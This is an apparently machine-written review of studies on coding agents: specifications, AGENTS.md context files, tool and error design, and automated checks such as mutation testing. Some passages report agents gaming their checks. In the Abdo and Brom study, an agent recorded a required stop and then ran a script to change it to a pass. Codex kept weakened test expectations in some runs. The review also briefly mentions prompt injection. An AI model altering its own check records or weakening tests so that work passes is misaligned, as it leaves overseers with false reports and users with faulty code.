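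An agent usually drafts these documents, and the person corrects the drafts. A misreading is much cheaper to fix in a paragraph than in finished code, provided that somebody reads the paragraph. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found that most users of these tools read specifications only partly or had another agent review them. They also compared what the tools' documentation prescribes. Three of the best known are:

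| | Spec Kit (GitHub) | Kiro (Amazon) | OpenSpec (Fission AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, in order | Specification, plan, tasks | Requirements, design, tasks | Proposal, specification of the change, design, tasks |
| Home of technical decisions | Plan | Design | Design |
| Human approval | User starts each step | Between phases | None required |
| After the code is finished | Team decides whether to update the specification | Specification of each feature stays current | Tool merges the change into a current specification and archives the record of the change |
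| Median length of a specification | 1,286 words | 877 words | 527 words for current specifications |

Spec Kit also has optional and preparatory steps around this core. *Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026) lists a "constitution" of project principles at the start, a round of clarifying questions, a checklist for the requirements, and an analysis of the documents before the agent writes code.

The same paper distinguishes three degrees of authority a specification can have over code. Suppose the shop later wants 100 orders per page instead of 50.

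- In spec-first development, the specification guides the original work and has no fixed role afterwards. A developer asks the agent for 100, and the old document may still contain 50.
- In spec-anchored development, the team keeps the specification current, so the same change updates both the document and the code.
- In spec-as-source development, the developer edits only the specification, and a tool generates the code from it again.

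Hartman classes Spec Kit as spec-first and names Tessl as an example of spec-as-source. OpenSpec's current specifications and Kiro's fit the middle description.

These documents are only instructions, so they don't guarantee that the agent will comply. Spec Kit's tasks include tests only if the user asks for them, and no program checks the code against the constitution. Hartman, who points this out, has an interest in doing so as a Databricks employee presenting a competing framework, but the point still holds.

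### What developers do with specifications

Most earlier evidence on spec-driven development came from the companies and people who promote it. In a study first posted in August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Google, compared advice about the method with how people use it. They analyzed Reddit discussions, interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built spec-driven development tools, and searched GitHub for specification files, which they found in 85,300 repositories. To leave out homework and brief experiments, they kept only repositories with an identifiable tool, at least ten stars, an open-source license and at least ten commits (saved changes) to specifications. That left 266 repositories with 36,890 files, 78% of them from OpenSpec.

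A language model then judged a sample of 1,000 documents. Nearly all of them contained requirements, but an estimated 77.6% also described how to build the software. In 58.2%, this implementation detail took up at least one section. Both Spec Kit and OpenSpec tell users to keep implementation detail out of the specification.

Most interviewees felt that specifications made agents more reliable and reduced debugging and rework, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of better models, which arrived over the same period. A few saw no benefit, and one preferred direct prompting to detailed plans. On Reddit, a team that had used the method for months wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." In its comparison, runs with specifications typically used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long.

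Agarwal and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit of a specification may come from the thinking it prompts in the developer, rather than from the agent having it. Writing one makes developers work out what they want before they delegate, and several interviewees described discovering undecided questions while reading the agent's draft. The researchers propose testing this by comparing tasks where the agent receives the specification, tasks where the developer writes one but withholds it, and tasks with none. If agents did as well when the specification was withheld as when they received it, a careful conversation or the planning mode built into many agents might be enough.

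### Text or executable checks

A long specification can also fail because the agent loses track of it. *CodeSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by turning the design into programs that the agent runs as it works.

1. The model divides the requested feature into smaller requirements.
2. For each one, it traces a chain through the parts of the code that have to work together, and cites evidence from the request and the repository for every link.
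3. It turns each chain into two kinds of check. Architecture checks look for missing parts, broken connections and interrupted flows of data. Behavior checks test outputs, boundary cases and changes of state.
4. The agent edits the code and reruns the checks until they all pass or it reaches its limit on interactions.

For the orders page, an architecture check might confirm that the page number in the URL reaches the database query, and a behavior check that page 25 returns three orders.

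A second version isolated the effect of executable checks by keeping the same chains but giving them to the agent as text. Both were tested on 30 tasks from FeatureBench, a benchmark of new features for existing repositories. On tasks with instructions of 3,000 to 5,000 words, the executable version passed an average of 71.8% of the required tests, compared with 43.8% for the text version. The two versions differed little on tasks with under 3,000 words of instructions or under 120 turns of interaction. This fits the idea that agents overlook details in long documents, but the groups are small because only 30 tasks were split by length.

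The overall gain is smaller. CodeSpec averaged 70.7% with its checks and 62.6% without them, and each average has an uncertainty of five or six points. It fully solved nine of the 30 tasks with the checks and seven without. The checks doubled the cost per task, from $0.09 to $0.18. On a larger set of 100 tasks, Wang and colleagues write that CodeSpec fully solved the most, but their table lists 17 for CodeSpec and 24 for Mini-SWE-Agent, so either the text or the table must be wrong.

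The model's checks also reflect its interpretation of the request. A model that takes "pagination" to mean infinite scrolling will write checks for infinite scrolling, and the finished code will pass them. Executable specifications help an agent stick to a design over a long task, but a person still has to confirm that the design is what they wanted. With any kind of check, an agent can also pass without doing the task the check is meant to verify.

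### What separates a good specification from a weak one

A template shows where information belongs, but not whether there is enough of it. In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) scored the specifications, plans and task lists of 114 open-source repositories on ten qualities, seven of them from an international standard for requirements. They then drew 40 practices from the best examples of each quality. A majority of the 15 practitioners they interviewed endorsed every practice.

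Many of the practices concern exact wording. One repository required query results within 5 seconds and limited that requirement to networks of up to 500 devices. Another set a target of 80% for test coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) and included the command that measures it. Each requirement should contain a single obligation, so that a reviewer can accept or reject it separately. Writers should mark undecided points with a label such as `NEEDS CLARIFICATION`, because an agent may otherwise fill the gap without telling anyone. One practitioner's team writes "must" instead of "should", since an agent may treat "should" as optional.

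Repositories in the top third for specification quality labeled 11.8% of their commits as bug fixes, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. This doesn't show that good specifications prevent bugs, because the groups contained different kinds of project. The top third had a median of 12.5 contributors, and the bottom third had 3. The bug-fix counts also depend on each team's habits, since commits were classified by how their messages began. A direct scan of the code for likely bugs and vulnerabilities gave mixed results.

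Abdo and Brom studied specification writing within a single workflow, their system for Claude Code. The user approves each document before the next stage starts, and a second agent reviews the document against a fixed list of defects. During the coding stage, a coordinating agent gives each task to a separate agent with a list of files it may change, then checks whether any other file in the project folder has changed.

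In the four projects with surviving review reports, the reviewing agent found a blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents on first reading, including every specification and every task list. The most common defects were technical claims without proof, acceptance criteria that depended on someone's opinion, and checks that nobody could run as written. Some of these findings may be false alarms. The reviewer was told that "no defect found" was the expected answer most of the time, but gave it in only five of 111 reports.

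The controls on the coding itself were weaker. Across nine features, the coordinating agent ran 247 checks for undeclared changes and flagged 11. The rules required it to stop each time, but only four of the checks led to a stop. In one case, it recorded a stop and then ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The script failed only because it edited the wrong line. Most of the 11 changes were harmless, and six came from a program that syncs files to the cloud. The agents that wrote the code left only one undeclared change in the project folder. But the case shows that a rule is weak when an agent applies it to itself. The study has no comparison group, and its authors designed the workflow and were its only users, so it can't show how much the approvals and reviews improved the results.

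### Whether to specify how as well as what

Tool makers mostly want a specification to describe what the software should do and leave technical decisions to a separate plan. But most tool users in Agarwal and colleagues' interviews mixed the two, adding technical detail where they expected the agent to do badly or where it couldn't know something, such as how an internal system reports errors. Developers also often discover what they want while working out how to build it, so separating the two cleanly at the start may not be realistic.

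The main drawback of implementation detail is that it goes out of date. Among the specifications that included it, 75% named things like functions, file paths or library versions. Those can change whenever someone reorganizes the code, which makes the specification less accurate even if the software behaves exactly as before. Detail that compensates for a weak agent may also become unnecessary as models improve.

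A technical detail can still be a requirement. Claudino and colleagues keep compatibility, interfaces and operating limits in the specification if the finished product must satisfy them. A reasonable test is whether the detail would still apply if someone rewrote the feature from scratch. For example, the format of the orders page's web address belongs in the specification if another program depends on it, while the name of the function that fetches the orders belongs in the plan, which the team can throw away. Stable knowledge that many tasks need, such as coding conventions, fits better in a context file than in every new specification.

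### Whether to keep the specification

Finished code can disagree with its specification for two reasons. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a login session that should expire after 30 minutes. If the agent builds it with a limit of 60 minutes, the code has drifted from the specification, but if the team later decides on 60 minutes and changes only the code, the specification has decayed. A check can detect the mismatch in both cases, but someone has to know whether the code or the specification is right.

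Practitioners manage specifications in three ways. Some keep one current specification for each feature and update it when the code changes. Some write a new one for each change and keep the old ones as a history. A few delete the specification once the code works, and rely on acceptance tests, an issue tracker or short notes beside the code. Most tool makers preferred the first approach, while tool users were divided.

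The repository data doesn't show which approach works best. In the sample, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit, but that doesn't show that people wrote them and forgot them. OpenSpec moves the record of each completed change to an archive folder, and the data lost a file's earlier history when it moved. These records also have no reason to change once they're finished. Among OpenSpec's current specifications, which are supposed to change, 47% had a single commit, compared with 95% of its archived ones. Even the 47% doesn't measure how many are out of date, because the features they describe may not have changed.

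The argument for keeping specifications is that they preserve intent. Code shows what the software does, but often not what anyone meant it to do or why they rejected the alternatives. Without a record, the next developer or agent has to guess. But most archived records are agents' descriptions of what changed, and they omit the reasons.

The argument for deleting old specifications is that a wrong one can be worse than none, particularly for a reader that takes text at face value. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment by Xu and Wu in which two coding agents encountered an outdated instruction file that conflicted with the existing code. Without a corrective instruction, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the file. Keeping old specifications in the same folders as the code gives an agent many more chances to make that mistake.

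A team can keep most of the benefit by treating the parts of a specification differently. It can turn the acceptance criteria into tests that run on every change, so that a test fails when the code doesn't meet them. It can keep the purpose, the exclusions and the reasons for important decisions in a short, current document, and leave finished plans and task lists in the version history, where people can find them but agents won't read them by default. For the orders page, this document might be only a few lines long. One line should explain that staff share links to individual pages, because otherwise someone may later replace the page numbers with infinite scrolling.

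## What information and tools does an agent need?

An agent starts a session with the user's request and whatever else the harness puts in the prompt. It has to discover the rest with its tools, including what the code looks like. A team can help by writing down what the agent couldn't easily work out and by providing tools that return clear, complete results. Most experiments so far have studied the written information, particularly the context file.

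### What goes into a context file

Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories for an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the top folder. In October 2026, 26.3% of them had at least one, compared with 59.6% of the 89 repositories with the most stars. When a repository had both, one usually just pointed to the other. The median length was 818 words, and a tenth of the repositories had more than 3,010 words.

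Zarzycki used language models to split the files into 341,852 statements and classify them. On average, 53% of a repository's statements were rules, 30% described the project, and the rest were references such as commands. The rules most often concerned code conventions, building the project and the agent's way of working. About half of the repositories required agents to verify their work before declaring it done. Three-quarters of the instructions came without a reason. The figures for topics are rough, because a human reviewer chose the same topic as the models at most half the time.

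A short context file for the shop website from the previous section might look like this:

> - Run `make setup` once. Run `make test FILE=<name>` to test a single file. The full test suite takes 25 minutes, so leave it to continuous integration.
> - Store amounts of money as whole cents. Decimals caused rounding errors in refunds.
> - Before changing the orders page, read `docs/orders.md`.
> - Before changing the database structure, read `docs/database.md`.

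The commands and the rule about money could matter in almost any task. The last two lines point to documents the agent needs only sometimes.

### How the file reaches the model

A large repository can have a context file in each of several folders, and harnesses differ in which ones they load. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Codex joins every AGENTS.md from the project's top folder down to the folder where the session starts, so an agent that starts at the top and later edits the payment code doesn't automatically receive the payment folder's file. Mistral Vibe and OpenCode add a nested file when the agent reads something in that file's folder, so rules about payments take up no space in the context while the agent works on page layout.

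Claude Code and Codex deliver the context file as instructions in a user message, while the code reaches the model as tool output. Model makers train models to rank tool output below instructions. This protects against prompt injection, where someone plants text in a file or web page to redirect the agent. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) argues that the same training makes an agent believe the context file over the code when the two disagree.

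### When the file is long or out of date

An OpenAI team whose agents wrote an entire product first tried putting everything into one big AGENTS.md. Lopopolo reports that the file took up space needed for the task, the code and the relevant documents. With so many rules marked as important, agents missed the ones that mattered. The rules went out of date, people stopped maintaining them, and a single block of text was hard to check automatically.

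The median file in Zarzycki's census is only about a thousand tokens long, so most files leave plenty of room for the task. The greater risk is that an agent overlooks one rule among many, though Lopopolo's evidence for this is one team's experience.

Outdated rules are a better documented problem. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the context file asked for one convention and the code used another, such as `print` instead of a logging library. The agents mostly followed the file, even when they noticed the conflict. Claude Code pointed it out in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86% of its choices in those runs matched the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

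Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's personal context file telling agents to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and no agent rewrote existing code. However, in all 40 projects, the documentation was outdated rather than the code. If a team had just documented a decision to replace `print` with logging, most of its code would still use `print`, and the added sentence would probably lead agents to keep copying the old style.

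An outdated path or command usually does less damage, because the agent soon runs into an error. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three instructions that had gone stale in real open-source projects. Agents using two models attempted 22 bug fixes in 732 runs, with the relevant instruction left stale, corrected or removed. They fixed the bug in nearly every run under all three conditions.

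One of the stale instructions was a test command for a folder that had moved. With it, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made about two more tool calls per run than with the correct command, an increase of a third. The researchers detected no extra effort in the other cases. But no agent corrected the file, so every later session that used the command would need the same extra calls. Deleting the command did not solve the problem either. In the run that the researchers show step by step, Sonnet had to work out for itself how to run the tests.

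### Documents the agent reads when it needs them

Lopopolo's team replaced its big file with an AGENTS.md of about 100 lines that indexes a `docs/` folder. The folder contains designs, plans, product specifications, reference material and a description of the database. Automatic checks look for broken structure and missing links, and an agent regularly searches for outdated documents and opens pull requests to correct them. The team also moved decisions from chat threads into the repository because its agents could not see the chats.

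A document is useful only if the agent opens it. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) reports that agents left to themselves opened the project's contribution policy in only 3.5% of 347 runs. An index entry should therefore state when to read the document, as the last two lines of the example do. The rule about cents is safer in the context file itself, because an agent may not realise that a task involves money until it has written the code.

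Skills standardize this arrangement. A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which has a name, a short description and then the instructions. The folder can also contain scripts and reference files. In most harnesses that support skills, the prompt starts with only the names and descriptions, and the full instructions load when the task needs them. If a team has 40 skills, each with a 30-word description and 1,500 words of instructions, the descriptions add 1,200 words to the starting prompt, whereas loading all the instructions would add 60,000.

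Nine of the eleven harnesses in Barbaste and colleagues' study support skills, and eight of those delay loading a skill's instructions. The agent usually decides whether to open a skill by reading its description, so a description like "Use when adding or changing a database table" is more useful than "Database help". Some harnesses also apply fixed conditions. Claude Code can activate a skill when the agent touches files that match a pattern, and OpenClaw leaves out skills that need a program the machine doesn't have.

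Skills also go out of date. Xu and Wu describe an example from the repository of Supabase, a database platform. For 13 days after Supabase's developers moved their dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, the skill file still listed version 18 and contained instructions for agents to skip the newer version's patterns.

### The ETH Zurich evaluation

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai tested whether context files help agents complete tasks. They used two sets of Python tasks. The first, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 tasks from 11 popular repositories, none of which had a context file written by its developers. The researchers therefore built a second set, CTXBench, with 138 bug fixes and new features from 12 lesser-known repositories that did have one.

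They compared three conditions:

- no context file;
- a file that the agent generated with its harness's recommended command;
- the file written by the repository's developers, which was possible only on CTXBench.

Four agents attempted each task once in each condition. On CTXBench, they solved the following shares:

| Agent | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
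| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither developers' files nor generated files made a statistically significant difference compared with having none. The developers' files raised the average by 2.4 points, but a gap that large would arise about one time in five even if the files had no effect. The average was significantly higher with developers' files than with generated ones, by 4.2 points, or 7% in relative terms. On SWE-bench Lite, generated files lowered the average by half a point, which was also not significant.

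Generated context files raised the cost per task by an average of 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, and the developers' files raised it by 19%. The main reason seems to be that agents followed the instructions in these files. The agents ran more tests, searched more and read more files. They used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when a context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not.

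Many of the context files included an overview of the repository, but agents with a context file took about as many steps to reach a relevant file as agents without one. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps, partly because it searched for the context file and reread it even though the text was already in its prompt. The length of the context file had no clear effect, though the longest developer-written file had only 2,003 words.

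Generated files may add little because they mostly repeat what the agent can read elsewhere. When the researchers deleted the rest of the documentation, generated files improved success by 2.7% on average and outperformed the developers' own files. A generated file may therefore be worthwhile in a poorly documented repository, though this test left out Claude Code.

Improving the task description helped much more than adding a context file. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the SWE-bench issues to include steps to reproduce the problem, the expected behavior and a specification. Without any context file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and the Qwen model's rose from 30.3% to 46.9%. The model that wrote the descriptions had access to the correct solution, though it was told not to reveal it, so a developer starting a new task may gain less. The result is still a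 reason to work on the specification before writing a general guide to the repository.

### Loading the file or leaving it to be read

Another experiment, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026), compared ways of delivering the information. Khatri ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, all from three Python repositories. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times with no context file, three times with the whole file in the prompt, and three times with a collection of documents to read on demand.

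| Agent | No file | Whole file in the prompt | Documents on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of these differences was significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. Khatri calculates that it would have failed to detect even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time. In two of the three repositories, the documents available on demand also contained far more text than the context file, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the delivery method.

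Khatri also looked at runs that failed only a few tests, where one missing fact might have let the agent pass. In one run, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. In others, the agent got details of the type system or the required behavior wrong. Khatri concluded that these agents lacked skill in designing and writing the code, which a general file about the repository wouldn't supply.

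The context file for opshin, a compiler, included a one-line warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, and this warning seems to have saved time. Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file, 2.4 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.7 times with documents on demand. The average time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. This result is tentative because it comes from only four or five tasks and did not appear with Codex.

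Studies may disagree about whether AGENTS.md files reduce an agent's work because the files contain different instructions. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a study by Lulla and colleagues of 124 pull requests, in which an agent typically finished faster and wrote less text with an AGENTS.md file. A file can save time by steering an agent away from slow commands, but it can also add work by asking for more tests and checks.

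### What the tests don't score

The experiments scored whether code passed tests, and most tests don't detect whether an agent used the team's logging library or followed its format for commit messages. An agent can obey every such rule without solving any more tasks, so these results don't necessarily contradict developers like Hashimoto, who reported that lines in AGENTS.md almost completely stopped bad behavior.

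Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mohammadi and colleagues directly scored agents' choice of coding conventions. Agents chose the preferred convention in 33% of decisions when they had no written standard, in all decisions when the standard agreed with the existing code, and in none when it recommended a worse practice. Xu and Wu's results also show that a context file can strongly shape code, even when the file is wrong.

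Teams have good reason to care about qualities that tests don't measure. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites a study finding that agents' pull requests need substantial revision to meet project conventions, and work by Hora and Robbes showing that agents add mocks (stand-ins for real parts of the program) in 36% of their test commits, compared with 26% for other contributors. A project that prefers tests against the real database could say so in its context file, and the benefit would show up in code review rather than in a benchmark score.

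A context file is most useful for what an agent can't easily infer and would otherwise get wrong. This includes unusual commands, slow operations and local conventions, but usually not a description of the folder layout. A team can test a line in the file by running a few typical tasks with and without it and looking for the behavior it is meant to change. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that without such a check, a missed instruction may go unnoticed.

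### How tool design affects an agent

A tool definition has a name, a description and a list of parameters. The model reads these before choosing a call, so they also work as instructions. In Claude Code's edit tool, for example, the model supplies the exact text to replace and the new text. The tool makes the change if the old text occurs exactly once in the file and returns an error otherwise.

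Other harnesses tolerate small mistakes. OpenCode tries nine ways of finding the text, including ignoring differences in spacing, and Gemini CLI uses a model to repair a failed edit. This tolerance avoids a retry when the model gets a space wrong, but the tool has to guard against changing the wrong lines. OpenCode also returns different errors for text it cannot find and text it finds in several places. The agent should reread the file if the text wasn't found, and include more surrounding lines if it was found in several places.

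Models also tend to call tools in particular ways. Gloaguen and colleagues note that companies now train their models to use the tools in the companies' own harnesses. This may be why OpenCode gives GPT models an editing format ported from Codex and gives other models a text-replacement tool. Hermes, an open-source harness from Nous Research, corrects small errors in the parameters that models pass to tools, such as the text "42" where the tool expects a number.

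A tool's description has to match what the tool does. OpenCode's edit tool comes with a warning that it will return an error if the agent hasn't read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that performs this check. The warning may encourage the model to read the file, but a developer would be wrong to treat it as an enforced limit.

Every tool definition also takes up part of the context window. Claude Code loads only its core tools at the start and lets the model search for the others. Codex does the same with tools that users connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to outside programs. Hermes switches to searching when the definitions of its connected tools would fill more than 10% of the context window. Pi omits MCP, and its documentation recommends command-line programs with a README file that the agent can read.

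Research on such choices goes back to SWE-agent, a 2024 system by Yang and colleagues that gave the model special commands for viewing and editing files. They called these commands an agent-computer interface. Khatri cites their work as evidence that harness design affects results independently of the model.

In the more recent results described earlier, Lin and colleagues' shell tool with hints helped GPT-5.4, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did about as well with a bare shell as with dedicated editing tools. Strong models apparently need less help with editing, but they can still make mistakes when a tool's output is misleading.

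### Output and error messages

Mehtiyev and colleagues observed a case of this with the outdated test command. The agent ran `pytest` and passed the output through `tail`, which keeps only the last lines. Because the folder had moved, `pytest` failed without running any tests. But a shell normally reports only whether the last program in such a chain succeeded, and `tail` did, so the agent received a success status. Sonnet first checked its fix this way in 19 of its 40 runs with the outdated command.

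A team can prevent this mistake with the shell setting `pipefail`, which makes the chain fail if any program in it fails. A test tool could also report how many tests ran and treat zero as a failure.

Agents have good reason to shorten output, because it stays in the history that the harness resends with every query. A better design saves the full output to a file and returns the status, the number of tests, the first failure and the file's location. The agent can then search the file if it needs more.

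Error messages can also explain how to fix the problem. Lopopolo's team wrote its own linters and put repair instructions in their messages. For the shop, "Forbidden type in refunds.py" would leave the agent to work out what is wrong, while "Store refund amounts as whole cents; use `to_cents()` from `money.py`" explains how to fix it. The instruction appears only when an agent breaks the rule, so it takes up no context space in other sessions.

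Xu and Wu cite their earlier work, in which agents followed steps suggested in a tool's error message when no other instruction covered the matter. Helpful messages are therefore effective, but a message from an untrusted program could mislead an agent. Limits on what tools may do have to address that risk.

### Why agents find code by plain search

An agent has to find code before it can edit it. Most of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied use ordinary text search, often with a fast program called ripgrep, together with searches for file names. None of them searches code with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Many applications that use language models search documents this way. They compute the embeddings in advance, store them in an index, and look for passages whose embeddings are close to that of the question.

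To change the orders page, an agent might search for "No orders yet", since that text appears on the screen. The search finds the file that displays the page. That file contains the name of the function that fetches the orders, and the agent can search for that name to find everywhere the program uses the function. The agent can change its search terms after each result, so it doesn't need the right file to come up first.

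Barbaste and colleagues suggest several reasons for this choice. Code already has exact names, file paths and types to search for. It also changes constantly, so a prebuilt index soon becomes outdated. Text search reads the current files and needs no extra system. They also cite the CodeRAG-Bench benchmark, in which retrieving extra material helped substantially with looking up documentation and using libraries, but helped little or not at all when the model already knew enough.

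These reasons are plausible, but the study describes what developers built and doesn't compare the two methods. Text search can fail when the request and the code use different words. For example, an agent searching for "refund" may miss a function called `reverse_charge`. The agent can try other terms, and a team can help by using the same word for the same thing throughout the code.

Aider does more to guide the search. It extracts the names of functions and other parts of the program, ranks them by relevance to the conversation, and gives the model a map that fits a set token limit, 1,024 by default. The map comes from the current code, unlike an overview in a context file. OpenCode uses language servers, the programs that mark errors in a code editor, to add warnings to the results of an edit.

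### Access to the running application

An agent can't tell whether a page looks right or loads quickly just by reading code. Lopopolo's team found that people had become the bottleneck in testing the product, so it gave agents direct access to the running application.

The team made it possible to start a separate copy of the application for each change. An agent controls that copy through Chrome's developer tools, which let it open pages, take screenshots and read a page's structure as text. To check a fix, it records the page's state, performs the user's actions, watches for errors and records the state again. If something is wrong, it edits the code, restarts the application and repeats the test.

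Each copy also has its own logs, metrics and traces. Logs are messages the program writes as it runs, metrics are measurements such as memory use, and traces record how long each part of a request takes. A collector sends them to small local databases, which the agent searches with the same query languages engineers use for such data. The team deletes the copy and its data when the task ends.

With this access, an agent can work on a requirement such as starting the service in under 800 milliseconds. The specification in the previous section required the shop's first page to load within one second with 100,000 test orders. An agent could load those orders, open the page and find that it takes three seconds. The trace might show that the database query accounts for 2.6 seconds of that. The agent could then change the query and measure again, without a person copying timings into the conversation.

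Lopopolo doesn't report a comparison with agents that lack this access, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Building the access also takes considerable work. A project without a visual interface may need only a command that starts the program and a readable log. A team can add browser control when people keep having to describe what's on the screen.

### Reproducible set-up

An agent can use all this only if the project installs and runs reliably. When it doesn't, the agent spends its time on missing libraries, and tests may fail for reasons unrelated to its change. In one of Mehtiyev and colleagues' tasks, the tests produced two errors because the machine lacked an outside module, and the agent had to recognise that neither error came from the bug it was fixing.

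Gloaguen and colleagues faced this problem for every repository version in CTXBench, and they had an agent prepare the environments. Its instructions were as follows:

1. List every command needed to set up the project from scratch.
2. Write a script, `run_tests.py`, that runs all the existing tests.
3. Have the script save a file that lists each test by name and whether it passed.
4. Confirm that most tests pass after running exactly the listed commands.

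The researchers kept a task if at least one test passed, and 87% of tasks did. This is a low standard for everyday work, where a team would want a list of every test that already fails before the agent changes anything. The agent can then rerun the tests after its edit and see which results changed.

A team can store one command for set-up and one for tests in the repository. It should specify exact library versions, because an agent may otherwise install a different version from the one that worked before. It also helps to try the commands on a clean machine, since a developer's own computer often has programs that the instructions leave out.

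Continuous integration should use the same commands as the agent. If the context file and the continuous integration service both use `make test`, moving a folder without updating the command breaks the build for everyone, and somebody will fix it that day. The outdated command in Mehtiyev and colleagues' study had survived two later edits to its file.

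## How can the environment tell good work from bad?

Once a project installs and runs reliably, the environment can check an agent's work automatically. Some checks are ordinary programs, such as type checkers and tests. Others are models that read the change and comment on it. Each kind misses some faults, and an agent can pass every check without doing what the user wanted.

### Guidance and feedback

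In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, Böckeler classifies controls by when they apply and how they work. Guides steer an agent before it acts, and sensors give it feedback afterwards. Computational controls are ordinary programs that give reliable, repeatable results, while inferential controls depend on a model's interpretation.

| | Computational | Inferential |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | A tool that applies a prewritten code change, such as moving a project to a new library version | A context file that describes the team's coding conventions |
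| Sensor | A test that fails if one part of the program uses another part it shouldn't | A model that reviews the finished change |

A team needs sensors to find out whether its guides worked, and guides to keep the agent from repeating its mistakes. Computational sensors are usually fast and cheap enough to run on every change. Model reviews are slower, more expensive and less consistent, but they can judge, for example, whether a solution is needlessly complicated.

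### One faulty change

Suppose the shop asks an agent to write code that lets staff refund part of an order. The agent's first version has five faults, and a different check finds each one.

| Check | Fault it finds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Type checker | The code passes the amount as text to a function that needs a whole number | Seconds |
| Linter | The code stores a handling fee as a decimal instead of whole cents | Seconds |
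| Tests | Staff can refund 6,000 cents on an order of 5,000 | Seconds for one file, 25 minutes for the full suite |
| Reviewing model | The agent wrote a new function for refund emails, although the project already had one | Minutes, plus a fee for the model |
| Monitoring after the merge | Staff can refund 3,000 cents twice on an order of 5,000 | The shop has already lost 1,000 cents |

The type checker and the linter don't run the code, so they can't check whether the refund rule is right. The test can, but it only tries a single refund that is too large. A reviewing model might have caught that two smaller refunds can together exceed the payment, but this one didn't. A nightly program that compares refunds with payments finally reports the over-refunded order.

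Faults are easier to fix the earlier a team finds them. Böckeler therefore recommends running fast checks before the agent's change joins the main code, then running them again afterwards along with slower checks, such as a broad review by a model.

A linter message that includes the correct fix, like the one about whole cents in the previous section, also gives the agent less reason to choose a bad one, such as disabling the rule for that line.

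Some checks can't identify the repair. Jarmak points out that a failing test may show a symptom without its cause, and that a compiler may point to a generated file when the fault is in the settings that produced it. A test with the wrong expected value can lead each new attempt further from correct behavior. A check's message should state the repair when the rule being checked determines it, and otherwise report what the check expected and what happened.

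### Why an agent's own tests are weak evidence

After the monitoring report, the agent changes the rule so that a refund can't exceed what is left of the payment. All the tests pass, but they also passed before the fix. The agent hadn't considered a second refund when it wrote the code and the tests, so the tests didn't check for one.

A model testing its own code tends to try the easy cases and check the results loosely. Test coverage doesn't reveal this because, as *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) points out, it records which lines ran, not whether a test verified what they did.

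*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley et al., 2026) examined the records of 675 runs in which Codex wrote tests for existing projects. In 11% of the runs, the agent kept a test with a faulty or weakened expectation, sometimes after recognizing that the program's behavior was wrong. In 56%, there was no sign that it had tried to measure coverage. The paper also cites *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) for the finding that tests can inherit mistakes from code the model wrote itself.

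### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A program makes many altered copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. It then runs the tests on each mutant. A mutant is "killed" if any test fails. The mutation score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number that could run.

The shop's corrected rule allows a refund if `amount <= paid - refunded`. Both existing tests use an order of 5,000 cents with no earlier refund. One passes if the program allows a refund of 1,000 cents, and the other passes if it refuses a refund of 6,000.

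| Mutant | Refund of 1,000 | Refund of 6,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `amount >= paid - refunded` | Refused, so the test fails | Allowed, so the test fails | Killed |
| `amount < paid - refunded` | Allowed | Refused | Survives |
| `amount <= paid + refunded` | Allowed | Refused | Survives |

The tests run the only line of the rule, so coverage is 100%, but the mutation score is one in three. The second mutant survives because no test refunds exactly the amount left, such as 3,000 cents after an earlier refund of 2,000. The third survives because no test tries a refund that an earlier one makes too large, such as 4,000 cents after 2,000. Adding these two tests would kill both mutants, and the 4,000-cent test would also have caught the original fault.

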